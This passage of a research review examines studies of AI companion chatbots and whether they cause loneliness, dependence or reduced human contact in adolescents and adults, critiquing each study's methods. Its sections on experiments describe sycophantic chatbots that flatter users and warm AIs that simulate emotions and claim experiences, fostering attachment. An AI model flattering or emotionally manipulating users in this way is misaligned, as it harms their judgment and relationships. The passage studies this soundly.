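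Separating the two can also reveal an effect that the simpler model misses. If using AI more than usual made people in the example less lonely by the next survey, with a within-person coefficient of −0.30, the benefit would exactly cancel the false effect, and the simpler model's estimate would be zero.

### What comes before dependence

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed Chinese pupils in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. Of the 5,057 who took part in the spring, 3,843 answered again, and their average age was 13.2. The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety and dependence on AI, which was measured with the five-statement AI Dependence Scale.

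Pupils who were more depressed in the spring were more dependent on AI in the autumn, after adjusting for their earlier dependence (coefficient 0.104). The coefficient for anxiety was 0.078. Both effects are medium-sized by the benchmarks Huang and colleagues use. Dependence in the spring did not significantly predict later depression or anxiety (0.018 for each). For depression, the p-value of 0.188 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.045, so a small harmful effect is possible, but a medium one is unlikely.

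This is weaker evidence that distress comes first than it looks, because two surveys are too few to fit a random-intercept model. Lasting differences between people can produce a one-way result if one trait is much more stable than the other. Suppose that depression correlates at 0.8 with itself between surveys, dependence at 0.3 with itself, and each at 0.2 with the other. A model without a random intercept would then estimate an effect of 0.15 from depression to dependence and only 0.04 in the other direction, even if neither affected the other.

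The pupils' reasons for using AI are more relevant to companionship. Those who used it in the spring to escape their problems or avoid being alone tended to be more dependent by the autumn (0.115 and 0.107), but using it for entertainment or information did not predict dependence. Depressed pupils also became slightly more inclined to use AI for escape (0.072) and company (0.050). Multiplying the two links for escape gives 0.072 × 0.115, or about 0.008, so escape accounts for only about 8% of the link between depression and later dependence.

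Huang and colleagues also report that the share of dependent pupils rose from 17.14% to 24.19% in about half a year. They counted pupils as dependent if their average answer was above 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A pupil who leaned towards disagreement on four of the five statements (answering 2) and towards agreement on one (answering 3) would average 2.2 and count as dependent. The average score rose more modestly, from 1.52 to 1.70.

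These results are dated, because in 2022 "AI" mostly meant voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaoai, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November. The definition of AI printed in the paper mentions ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, so the pupils can't have read exactly that wording that spring. Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI was unnecessary "at present". Dependence on a speaker that plays music and answers questions may well be harmless, but that is little reassurance about a companion character that remembers earlier conversations.

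Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn found a similar order in adults who could use modern chatbots. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, at four-month intervals. The study had 2,149 participants, with an average age of 40 (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions in the previous four months. People who felt more emotionally isolated or less socially connected tended to use chatbots more in these ways four months later.

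Major life events such as a breakup or a move could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use, so Folk and Dunn asked participants about a list of them. These events did not predict later increases in chatbot use, so they are less likely to explain the result, though the list can't have covered everything that makes people lonely.

Another way to study dependence is to see who stops using the app. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI aged 18 to 90 and reached 439 of them again after about a year, of whom 108 had stopped using it. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start had nearly twice the odds of still using it (odds ratio 1.95). But those who used chatbots mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than people who used them equally intensively for other reasons (odds ratio 1.03,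 interval 0.81 to 1.31).

That is some evidence against the idea that companionship makes an app especially hard to give up. However, the companionship users who returned were using it 0.40 standard deviations more intensively a year later than others who had started at the same intensity. Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had tried to stop and failed, so their study can't distinguish dependence from continued enjoyment.

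### Whether loneliness follows AI use

Folk and Dunn found that when people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, but their scores on a broader measure of social connection did not decline significantly.

Dunn offers a plausible explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatting is unlikely to change it, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. A person may feel more isolated for a few months and still see themselves as someone with good friends.

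Chance could also explain the difference. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, and they describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Even if neither outcome were affected, two independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one significant result. A study that named emotional isolation as its main outcome in advance would be more convincing.

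Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found signs of both benefit and harm among Chinese students. The study surveyed students aged 17 to 24 (average 19.4) three times in one term, about eight weeks apart. Of the 1,500 who gave valid answers to the first survey, 1,200 completed all three. The students rated how supported they felt by chatbots, using statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for".

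Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. The coefficient of −0.166 corresponds to a little under one point on a loneliness scale from 8 to 32. Between the first and second surveys, the link was much weaker and not significant (−0.043).

The harmful path ran through social anxiety. In both intervals, students who felt more supported by AI were more socially anxious at the next survey (0.161 and 0.158), and socially anxious students later became lonelier (0.198 and 0.232). From the first survey to the third, this path comes to 0.161 × 0.232, or about 0.04. AI might make talking to people feel harder by comparison, but Hu accepts that anxious students may instead rely more on a conversation partner that can't judge them.

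The apparent benefit went to students who already had support from family and friends. Among those with strong support, the coefficient between feeling supported by AI and later loneliness was −0.287, compared with −0.023, or almost zero, among those with weak support. Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues found a similar "rich get richer" pattern among early internet users.

Several problems make Hu's results less secure than the small p-values suggest:

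- Hu tried to fit a random-intercept model, but the software could not find a stable solution. The coefficients for social anxiety are about as large as the false effect in the example above, so they could reflect lasting differences between students.
- Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of who was in which class. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so the 1,200 students probably carry less information than 1,200 unrelated people would.
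- The share of students above the cut-off for moderate depression is 55.0% in the second survey and 72.9% in the third, yet the average scores are almost identical (12.39 and 12.45), as is their spread. These figures are hard to reconcile.

The measure also makes a study more likely to find a benefit, because students whom the chatbot comforts will report feeling supported and those who find it useless will not. The scale therefore partly measures whether the chatbot has worked for someone, so we can't infer from Hu's result what happens to the average user.

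In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. They collected everything that 1,984 Replika users of unknown age had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with three groups who had previously written in similar ways. One group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, one about voice assistants, and one about neither.

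The researchers then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between people, much as a random-intercept model does. The share of posts that a language classifier labelled as lonely rose 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users, depending on the comparison group. For posts suggesting suicidal thoughts, the extra rise was 0.61 to 1.39 points.

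But the Replika forum may have caused some of this change. People there discuss why they wanted a companion, so someone who has been lonely for years may start writing about it only after joining. People who join a forum about Alexa have less reason to mention loneliness. The researchers also dated the start of AI use from the first forum post, which may have come months after the person installed the app.

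Events in people's lives are another possible cause. The researchers also interviewed 18 adult users. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that many had turned to AI after a bereavement or breakup, or while lonely. Someone whose partner has just died may install Replika and write sadder posts for a year, whatever the app does. Matching people on their earlier posts can't correct for a loss that happened after those posts.

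### Whether lost human contact explains the link

In the Aalto University article, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that people with AI companions "stop reaching out" over time. The interviews give this some support, but Reddit posts don't show how often people see their friends. Zhang and colleagues tried to test displacement more directly.

Well-being was again measured with six questions. Intensive AI use at the first survey had no clear direct link with well-being a year later (−0.03, interval −0.13 to 0.06). Intensive use at the second survey was linked to lower well-being at that same survey (−0.08, interval −0.14 to −0.01), even among people who had started with the same level of well-being.

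Zhang and colleagues connect the two surveys through the persistence of use. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (0.42), and multiplying this figure by −0.08 gives an indirect link of −0.03. But the −0.08 comes from comparing answers given on the same day. If a man lost his job between the surveys and passed the time on Character.AI, his unhappiness would appear in the model as a result of his chatting.

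The displacement test adds time spent with people in person. In simplified form, its two equations are:

Contact at survey 2 = d × AI use at survey 2 + background + error

Well-being at survey 2 = b × contact at survey 2 + AI use at both surveys + well-being at survey 1 + background + error

More intensive users spent less time with people (d = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (b = 0.14). If both relationships were causal, a one standard deviation increase in use would lower well-being by only about 0.02 standard deviations (0.17 × 0.14) through reduced time with people.

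The first equation does not include earlier contact with other people, because Zhang and colleagues asked about contact only at the second survey. Suppose Ruth has spent 20 minutes a day with other people for years and chats with characters every evening, while Dana has always spent three hours a day with people and rarely opens the app. Neither has lost any contact, but a sample of people like them would produce a strongly negative d, which would look like displacement.

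Asking about contact in both surveys would have shown that nothing had changed for either of them. Researchers would need at least three surveys to test whether a rise in AI use came before a fall in contact, and whether the fall in contact came before a fall in well-being.

### Who stops answering

Some participants drop out of long studies, and they may differ from those who stay. Suppose 40 of 100 heavy users become lonelier during a study. If 30 of those 40 stop answering, along with 15 of the other 60, the researchers would find that 10 of the remaining 55 became lonelier, a rate of 18% instead of 40%.

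Huang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the people who stayed with those who left, as did Hu. In both studies, the two groups differed only slightly in distress at the start. The check is useful but limited. In the example, the leavers and stayers could have been identical at the first survey, because what made the leavers leave happened afterwards.

Drop-out was much higher in the two studies of adults. Hedrih reports that 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their sample, mostly because people had left Prolific, the recruitment website. Intensive users were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being, which explains part of the fall in average life satisfaction from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second.

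Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. They first estimated each person's probability of returning, based on their answers at the start and the number of tasks they had previously completed on Prolific. They then added a term to their models that is largest for people who returned despite a low estimated probability. If these people are happier than the model would otherwise predict, whatever brought them back is probably associated with being happier. In that case, the people who left were probably less happy than predicted, and the term adjusts for this.

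The correction relies on a variable that should affect whether people return but have no other connection with the outcome, in this case experience on Prolific. That condition may not hold perfectly, because people who spend many hours on paid surveys may have less time for company. Participants who returned although they were unlikely to reported more time with people (0.18). If the method's assumptions hold, those who left had less human contact than the model would otherwise predict. But the same result could arise because people with less experience on Prolific have more time for company. The correction should reduce the error caused by dropout, but nobody can check how well it worked without finding the people who left.

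### Where the studies agree and conflict

| Study | People | Follow-up | Completed it | What earlier AI use, dependence or support predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Chinese pupils, average age 13.2 | 2 surveys in 2022 | 76% | No clear change in depression or anxiety |
| Folk and Dunn | Adults, average age 40 | 4 surveys over 12 months | 46% | More emotional isolation, no clear change in social connection |
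| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users, 18 and over | 2 surveys, 12 months apart | 37% | No clear direct link with well-being |
| Hu | Chinese students aged 17–24 | 3 surveys over about 4 months | 80% | Less loneliness in one interval, more social anxiety in both |
| Yuan and colleagues | Replika users on Reddit, ages unknown | Posts over 2 years | Does not apply | More posts expressing loneliness and suicidal thoughts |

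The best-supported finding is that distress comes before AI use or dependence. Huang and colleagues found this in adolescents, and Folk and Dunn found it in adults, using different measures and technology. Interviews by Yuan and colleagues are consistent with it. Much of the loneliness among companion users therefore probably began before they started using companions.

The studies conflict on whether AI use later makes people feel worse, partly because they measured different things. A person could score high on dependence on a voice assistant, for example, but low on social chatting with a chatbot or feeling cared for by one. The time between surveys also matters. If a month of heavy use makes someone lonelier for a few months, surveys four months apart might detect it, but surveys a year apart would miss it. A single study that took all these measures from the same people every month or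 two could show how much of the conflict comes from these differences in method.

The five studies offer very little evidence on displacement because none of them measured how much time people spent with others both before and after a change in AI use. Ha's planned study of adolescents and their romantic partners could help fill this gap.

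## What randomised experiments have found

Randomised experiments largely avoid the confounding that weakens surveys and panel studies. Researchers have used them to test whether a chat immediately relieves loneliness, whether daily use helps over several weeks, whether people come to need the AI, and what happens when they stop using it. Almost all participants have been adults. One exception is the experiment in which 11- to 15-year-olds read chatbot transcripts, but it measured only their first impressions.

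### Relief after a single chat

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned online workers (average age 41) to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. The workers rated their loneliness before and afterwards on a 100-point scale, using three questions from the UCLA scale.

| How people spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
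| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing, alone | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

How much the chatbot appeared to reduce loneliness depends on the comparison. Compared with doing nothing, the benefit was 11.7 points (interval about 7 to 16, calculated from the reported tests), but about two fifths of that gap arose because sitting alone made people lonelier. Compared with YouTube, the benefit was only 3.7 points (interval about −1 to 8), so although loneliness fell significantly after the chatbot and not after YouTube, the experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot was better. The chatbot and the human partner had almost the same effect, but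 the interval for that difference extends more than 6 points each way, so the experiment was too small to show that they are equally good.

The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question. Their conclusions held when they included these people. Among those who chatted with the disguised AI, the researchers analysed only the 37% who believed it was a person. This exclusion is harder to dismiss because people who are easily convinced may differ from the rest, so the 9.9-point drop does not show that believing the partner is human adds to the relief.

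In another experiment with 1,381 adults (average age 40), De Freitas and colleagues compared the companion with an unemotional assistant and with a chatbot limited to simple tasks. They concluded that the relief depended more on whether people felt heard than on how well the chatbot conversed.

### Daily use over one to four weeks

The relief from loneliness after a chat with an AI companion seems to fade by the next day. De Freitas and colleagues had adults (average age 40) chat with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who completed the chats, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The scores after a chat were about 5 points below the control group's, which implies that the control group averaged roughly 36, so users were about as lonely just before each chat as people without a chatbot.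 De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes the relief as acute, not durable.

The control group's loneliness also fell, by about 1.4 points a day. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring. Without a control group, it would have been easy to credit the chatbot with this decline.

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) tested whether two weeks of daily chats would reduce loneliness for longer. The participants were 296 first-semester university students, most of them presumably 18 or 19. According to the University of British Columbia article *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, some texted a fellow student they did not know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote one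 sentence a day in a journal.

On day 15, only the students who had texted a peer were less lonely than at the start. Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Li told 404 Media, a technology news site, that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after a chat. The day-15 result is therefore compatible with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured within minutes.

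Sam's messages contained more signs of empathy than the peers' messages, but the students were more likely to reciprocate a peer's empathy. Li thinks the conversations with the chatbot may have lacked the chance for students to give support, because supporting someone makes people feel that they matter. The experiment did not test this directly, but researchers could do so by comparing peers who support each other with peers who only listen.

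De Freitas, whose own results point the other way, notes that the students with human partners had met them briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. A peer on the same campus could also become a friend or introduce the student to others. The peer's advantage may therefore come partly from the prospect of a real friendship, and not just from texting with a human. Adolescents who chose a chatbot over a classmate would give up that prospect.

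In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 (average 34) to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing nonsocial word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 completed the study. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers satisfaction with friendships and having support in a crisis.

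The trial was too small to rule out an effect of Replika. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the confidence interval for a difference would extend about 0.3 standard deviations each way. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit or harm three times as large as the 0.10 discussed earlier.

One difference was that Replika users reported a stronger need for company, support or someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks (1.94 against 1.49), but not at the end of the study. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. This need could encourage someone to ring a friend, but it could also be a sign that the chatbot had left them wanting company.

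People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also thought it had helped their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But their social health scores were not significantly different. As with self-attributed displacement, people's beliefs about how AI has affected their relationships can differ from other measures.

### Assigned conditions and chosen hours

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers work at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence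 or problematic use.

The randomised result can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. Loneliness and socialising both declined slightly over the four weeks, but loneliness also fell in De Freitas and colleagues' control group, so scores can drift without any AI.

The more worrying finding comes from a comparison that was not randomised. People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and were more prone to problematic use. According to Guingrich and Graziano, these links were small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06 in either direction.

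Both results could arise even if ChatGPT affected nobody. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to type and 100 to talk, and 30 in each group go through a breakup during the month. Those 30 chat for half an hour a day, and 60% of them end the month lonely. The other 70 chat for five minutes a day, and 20% of them end it lonely. Each group then has 18 + 14 = 32 lonely people, so the researchers correctly find no difference between typing and talking. But heavy users are three times as likely as light users to be lonely, because of the breakups.

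Heavy use could also be harmful, which would produce the same correlation. To test this, researchers would have to assign usage time as well, for instance by limiting some people to five minutes a day and asking others to do 30.

### Whether people come to need the AI

The strongest randomised evidence on dependence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same language model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a "steering vector", to the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences.

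People who talked to the warm versions were sadder when the conversations ended than those who talked to the cold ones, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale. They also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future (5.8 points). Yet they lost some of their enthusiasm, finding the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold group did in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction research, in which people may keep "wanting" something even as they "like" it less.

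Sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell in 23% of participants. The researchers estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, or about 25% of users against 21%. They estimate one more for every 11 people who discuss emotional topics with a warm AI instead of politics with a cold one.

These figures do not mean that a quarter of users became dependent. The pattern depends on which way two ratings move, so it can include people who were barely sad. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often a little sad when something pleasant ends. Kirk and colleagues did not establish whether anyone needed the AI in order to calm down, or had tried and failed to stop using it.

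A behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Participants given warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so overall than those given cold ones.

Attachment and the wish for future companionship were strongest with the moderately warm version of the chatbot. People may have found the warmest version excessive. A test that compared only the two extremes would therefore underestimate how much attachment a chatbot's style can produce.

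The greater attachment had no detectable effect on people's social lives. Kirk and colleagues combined questions on loneliness and social connectedness into a single score, and the warm and cold groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.10). This null result is more informative than Guingrich and Graziano's because the interval excludes all but small effects. But the study compared two styles of AI, so it doesn't show what would have happened to these people without AI.

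Researchers can also look for dependence by checking who continues when they are no longer paid. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's experiment ended, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had continued chatting, while 62% of the word-game group had continued playing. In Li's experiment, students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal group.

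Evidently, most people who try an AI companion at a researcher's request don't become dependent on it. But continued use is a crude measure of dependence. Someone can do a crossword every day without being dependent on it, though one of the 14 people who kept using Replika might be dependent.

### What flattery does to people's view of their friends

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,075 American adults to test whether sycophantic AI affects human relationships. In one, described earlier, a single flattering chat made people expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

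The other experiments suggest why. When 228 people rated what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, they valued emotional support 0.77 standard deviations more from someone close to them than from AI, and recognition of their strengths 0.64 more. Yet when another 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, those with the sycophantic version rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher and its recognition of their strengths 0.73 higher. They did not find its information significantly more useful.

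The longest of the five experiments lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 adults. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot.

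They were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (a gap of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent practically the same amount of time with others (−0.03).

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing other people with the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This smaller difference statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. That figure is less secure than the effect itself, because the researchers assigned the chatbot's style but not how understood people felt. Someone who had a bad week with their friends might both feel less understood by them and enjoy their company less.

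The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the sycophantic chatbot turned people against their friends by taking the user's side in quarrels. In a further 1,099 people, they found no increase in blame towards the other person after one conversation, though twelve conversations might have a different effect.

The experiment made differences between the chatbots easier to find than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and used a second AI step to remove validation from the neutral chatbot's replies. Commercial chatbots probably fall somewhere between the two versions. The reported drop in satisfaction is a comparison with the neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that people who confide in AI are less satisfied than people who don't use it.

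These findings don't establish that AI changes how people treat each other. Participants reported their expectations, their satisfaction and whom they would ask for advice, but nobody observed them with their friends or asked the friends whether anything had changed.

People may still prefer the sycophantic style. In the last of the experiments, 500 adults tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

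### Giving up AI for two weeks

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 adult ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during the ban.

Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (interval about 0.01 to 0.19). They also interacted with others in person more often (0.18, interval about 0.03 to 0.34) and felt more supported. In the daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people (0.15), and this gap widened over the two weeks. The difference in time spent socialising also widened, but it was not significant overall. Working time and emotional state did not change significantly.

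Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The interval, from about 0.03 to 0.30, includes the earlier 0.10, so this isn't evidence that the benefit grew. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. Those who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it less than the others, which may be why the difference lasted. But the usage records that some participants shared did not differ significantly between the groups.

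This is the best evidence so far that AI use can reduce human contact, but it isn't evidence about companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has just spent two weeks without AI may expect to have been more sociable and answer accordingly. Zhao and colleagues had the control group abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem, but one day is still very different from two weeks. Phone records or reports from friends would be less affected by such expectations.

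Those who complied with the two-week ban received an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The money may have encouraged people to stay in the study, since 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. It probably didn't reduce loneliness by cheering people up, because their emotional state did not improve. The researchers got similar estimates when they gave extra weight to the kinds of people who had dropped out.

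Payment also affected who took part. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who felt they could not do without it probably refused, so the experiment may leave out the most dependent users. Among the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% complied fully, which suggests that most of these volunteers could stop using AI if someone paid them to.

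When asked how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the two-week group described improvements, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed results. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. Giving up a game or a video site might have freed time in the same way, so a third group that gave up something other than AI would show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

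### Why the answers differ

Researchers can't infer the effect of adding AI to someone's life from the effect of removing it, or the reverse. Callum, the 16-year-old who told a chatbot about his day instead of ringing his cousin, started ringing again when his parents blocked the app. But if researchers gave a companion to a boy who already rings his cousin every day, three weeks of short chats might not change that habit. And a girl whose friends drifted away while she was absorbed in a chatbot may have nobody to ring once it is gone, so removing it would not restore those friendships.

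The studies also differ in how much and how long participants had used AI. Ten minutes a day with Replika for 21 days comes to three and a half hours. Zhao and colleagues studied people who had already been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. People may gradually stop asking each other for help, and an experiment that introduces AI for three weeks would mostly miss this change.

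The comparison condition matters just as much. Li's chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as journaling did, and less than a peer did. A student who would otherwise write in a diary would lose little by chatting with Sam, but one who would otherwise text a classmate would lose something valuable. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that companions might help isolated people, such as elderly adults, more than they help students surrounded by potential friends. The same may be true of isolated adolescents, but neither the journal nor the peer comparison shows what they would do without AI.

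People who receive a chatbot from a researcher differ from those who seek one out. If companions made one person in ten lonelier by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 12,500 participants in two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a simple comparison. If they recruited only susceptible people, about 125 would be enough. Non-experimental studies of people who chose to use companions include more susceptible people but reintroduce selection bias.

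### Contact or only mood

Most of the experiments measured feelings, not human contact.

| Experiment | Measure closest to human contact | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | None, only loneliness at the time | Bears on mood |
| Li | None, only mood and loneliness over two weeks | Bears on what a human partner adds |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Satisfaction with relationships | No significant difference from word games |
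| Fang and colleagues | Socialising with people | No significant effect of assigned conditions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Social connectedness, combined with loneliness | No clear difference between warm and cold AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Time with others, and whom people would ask for advice | No change in time, but more inclined to ask AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | In-person interaction | More of it without AI |

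Only Zhao and colleagues found a change in human contact that they could attribute to AI, and it occurred among adults who used AI mainly for practical tasks. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is relevant to whether people stop asking each other for advice, but people who say they are inclined to ask a chatbot may not end up talking to their friends less.

Li's experiment supports a different part of the case against companions, that the human contact people lose would have done them more good than the AI does. It doesn't show that companions reduce human contact, because the researchers assigned students to text either a person or a machine, and those who chatted with Sam were still free to see their friends.

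## Whether findings on adults hold for adolescents

The youngest people to chat with an AI in the experiments on AI companionship were probably the first-semester university students who exchanged messages with "Sam". Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* that most research on generative AI and mental health concerns adults, and that most evidence on adolescents comes from one-time surveys.

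Reviews of research on adolescents can also include adults. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of research on "adolescents and young adults", defines that group as people aged 15 to 39. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* covers 19 studies of digital tools for people aged 24 or under. Only four of these studies enrolled under-18s alone, and nine combined minors with adults and did not separate their results by age.

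### Trials with minors

Researchers have run randomised trials of chatbots with adolescents, but apparently not of companion chatbots. Matheson, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, randomly assigned 1,715 Brazilians aged 13 to 18 to a chatbot called Topity or to no help. Topity follows fixed rules and guides users through short exercises about body image. After three days of access, body image had improved by 0.10 to 0.26 standard deviations compared with the control group, depending on when it was measured. A scripted exercise programme is too unlike a companion for this result to carry over, but the trial shows that large chatbot experiments with minors are possible.

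Neugnot-Cerioli describes an experiment with high-school mathematics students that is closer to a test of dependence. The students practised with a GPT-4 tutor, which the researchers then took away. Students who had used an ordinary chat interface did worse once it was gone, while a version that gave hints reduced this harm. The experiment concerned reliance on AI for a task, but researchers could use the same design to study how adolescents calm themselves after losing an AI companion.

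Chen, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Guiding Adolescents’ Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, plan to teach 300 students how to use AI for emotional support and compare them with 200 others. The trial is under way and runs until the end of 2027. Its main outcomes are students' feelings and grades, so it may provide little evidence about displacement.

### Reasons to expect larger or smaller effects

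Ha and colleagues argue that adolescents could lose more than adults from AI companionship because they are still learning how to have relationships. An adult who avoids arguments for a year probably still knows how to settle one, but a 13-year-old may not have learned yet. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would require tracking adolescents' social skills for years.

Adolescents are also more sensitive to social approval than adults are, so a chatbot's praise might affect them more. But caring about peers' approval could also protect them, if a chatbot's praise means little to a girl who wants to impress her classmates. Neither possibility has been tested with AI companions.

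A third reason is that adolescents may be quicker to see a chatbot as human-like. Researchers have partly tested this, with mixed results.

School guarantees adolescents some human contact, while an adult who lives alone and works from home could go days without any. Suppose a 14-year-old spends 30 hours a week at school and ten with friends outside it, then starts spending two of those ten with a chatbot instead. She loses 5% of her total time with people, but 20% of her time with people she has chosen. School probably does more to prevent complete isolation than to protect adolescents' friendships.

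Parents can also limit use, provided they know about it. No experiment has tested how much their rules reduce dependence or displacement.

The novelty of AI companions may wear off. Kirk and colleagues found that adults' enthusiasm for a warm AI declined over four weeks, though their attachment did not. Fading novelty would make effects smaller in adolescents than in adults only if adolescents lost interest faster, and no study has compared how quickly the two groups lose interest.

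### How adolescents rate a warm chatbot

The best experimental evidence on adolescents comes from Kim and colleagues, who recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children online. The children were 11 to 15 years old (average 13). Every participant read two transcripts, in random order, of a chatbot talking with a student whose group had ignored them. In the relational transcript, the chatbot told the student, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the openly non-human one, it said that AI has no feelings and that many students feel similarly. In both, it encouraged the student to talk to the group.

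| Adolescents' rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Openly non-human | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
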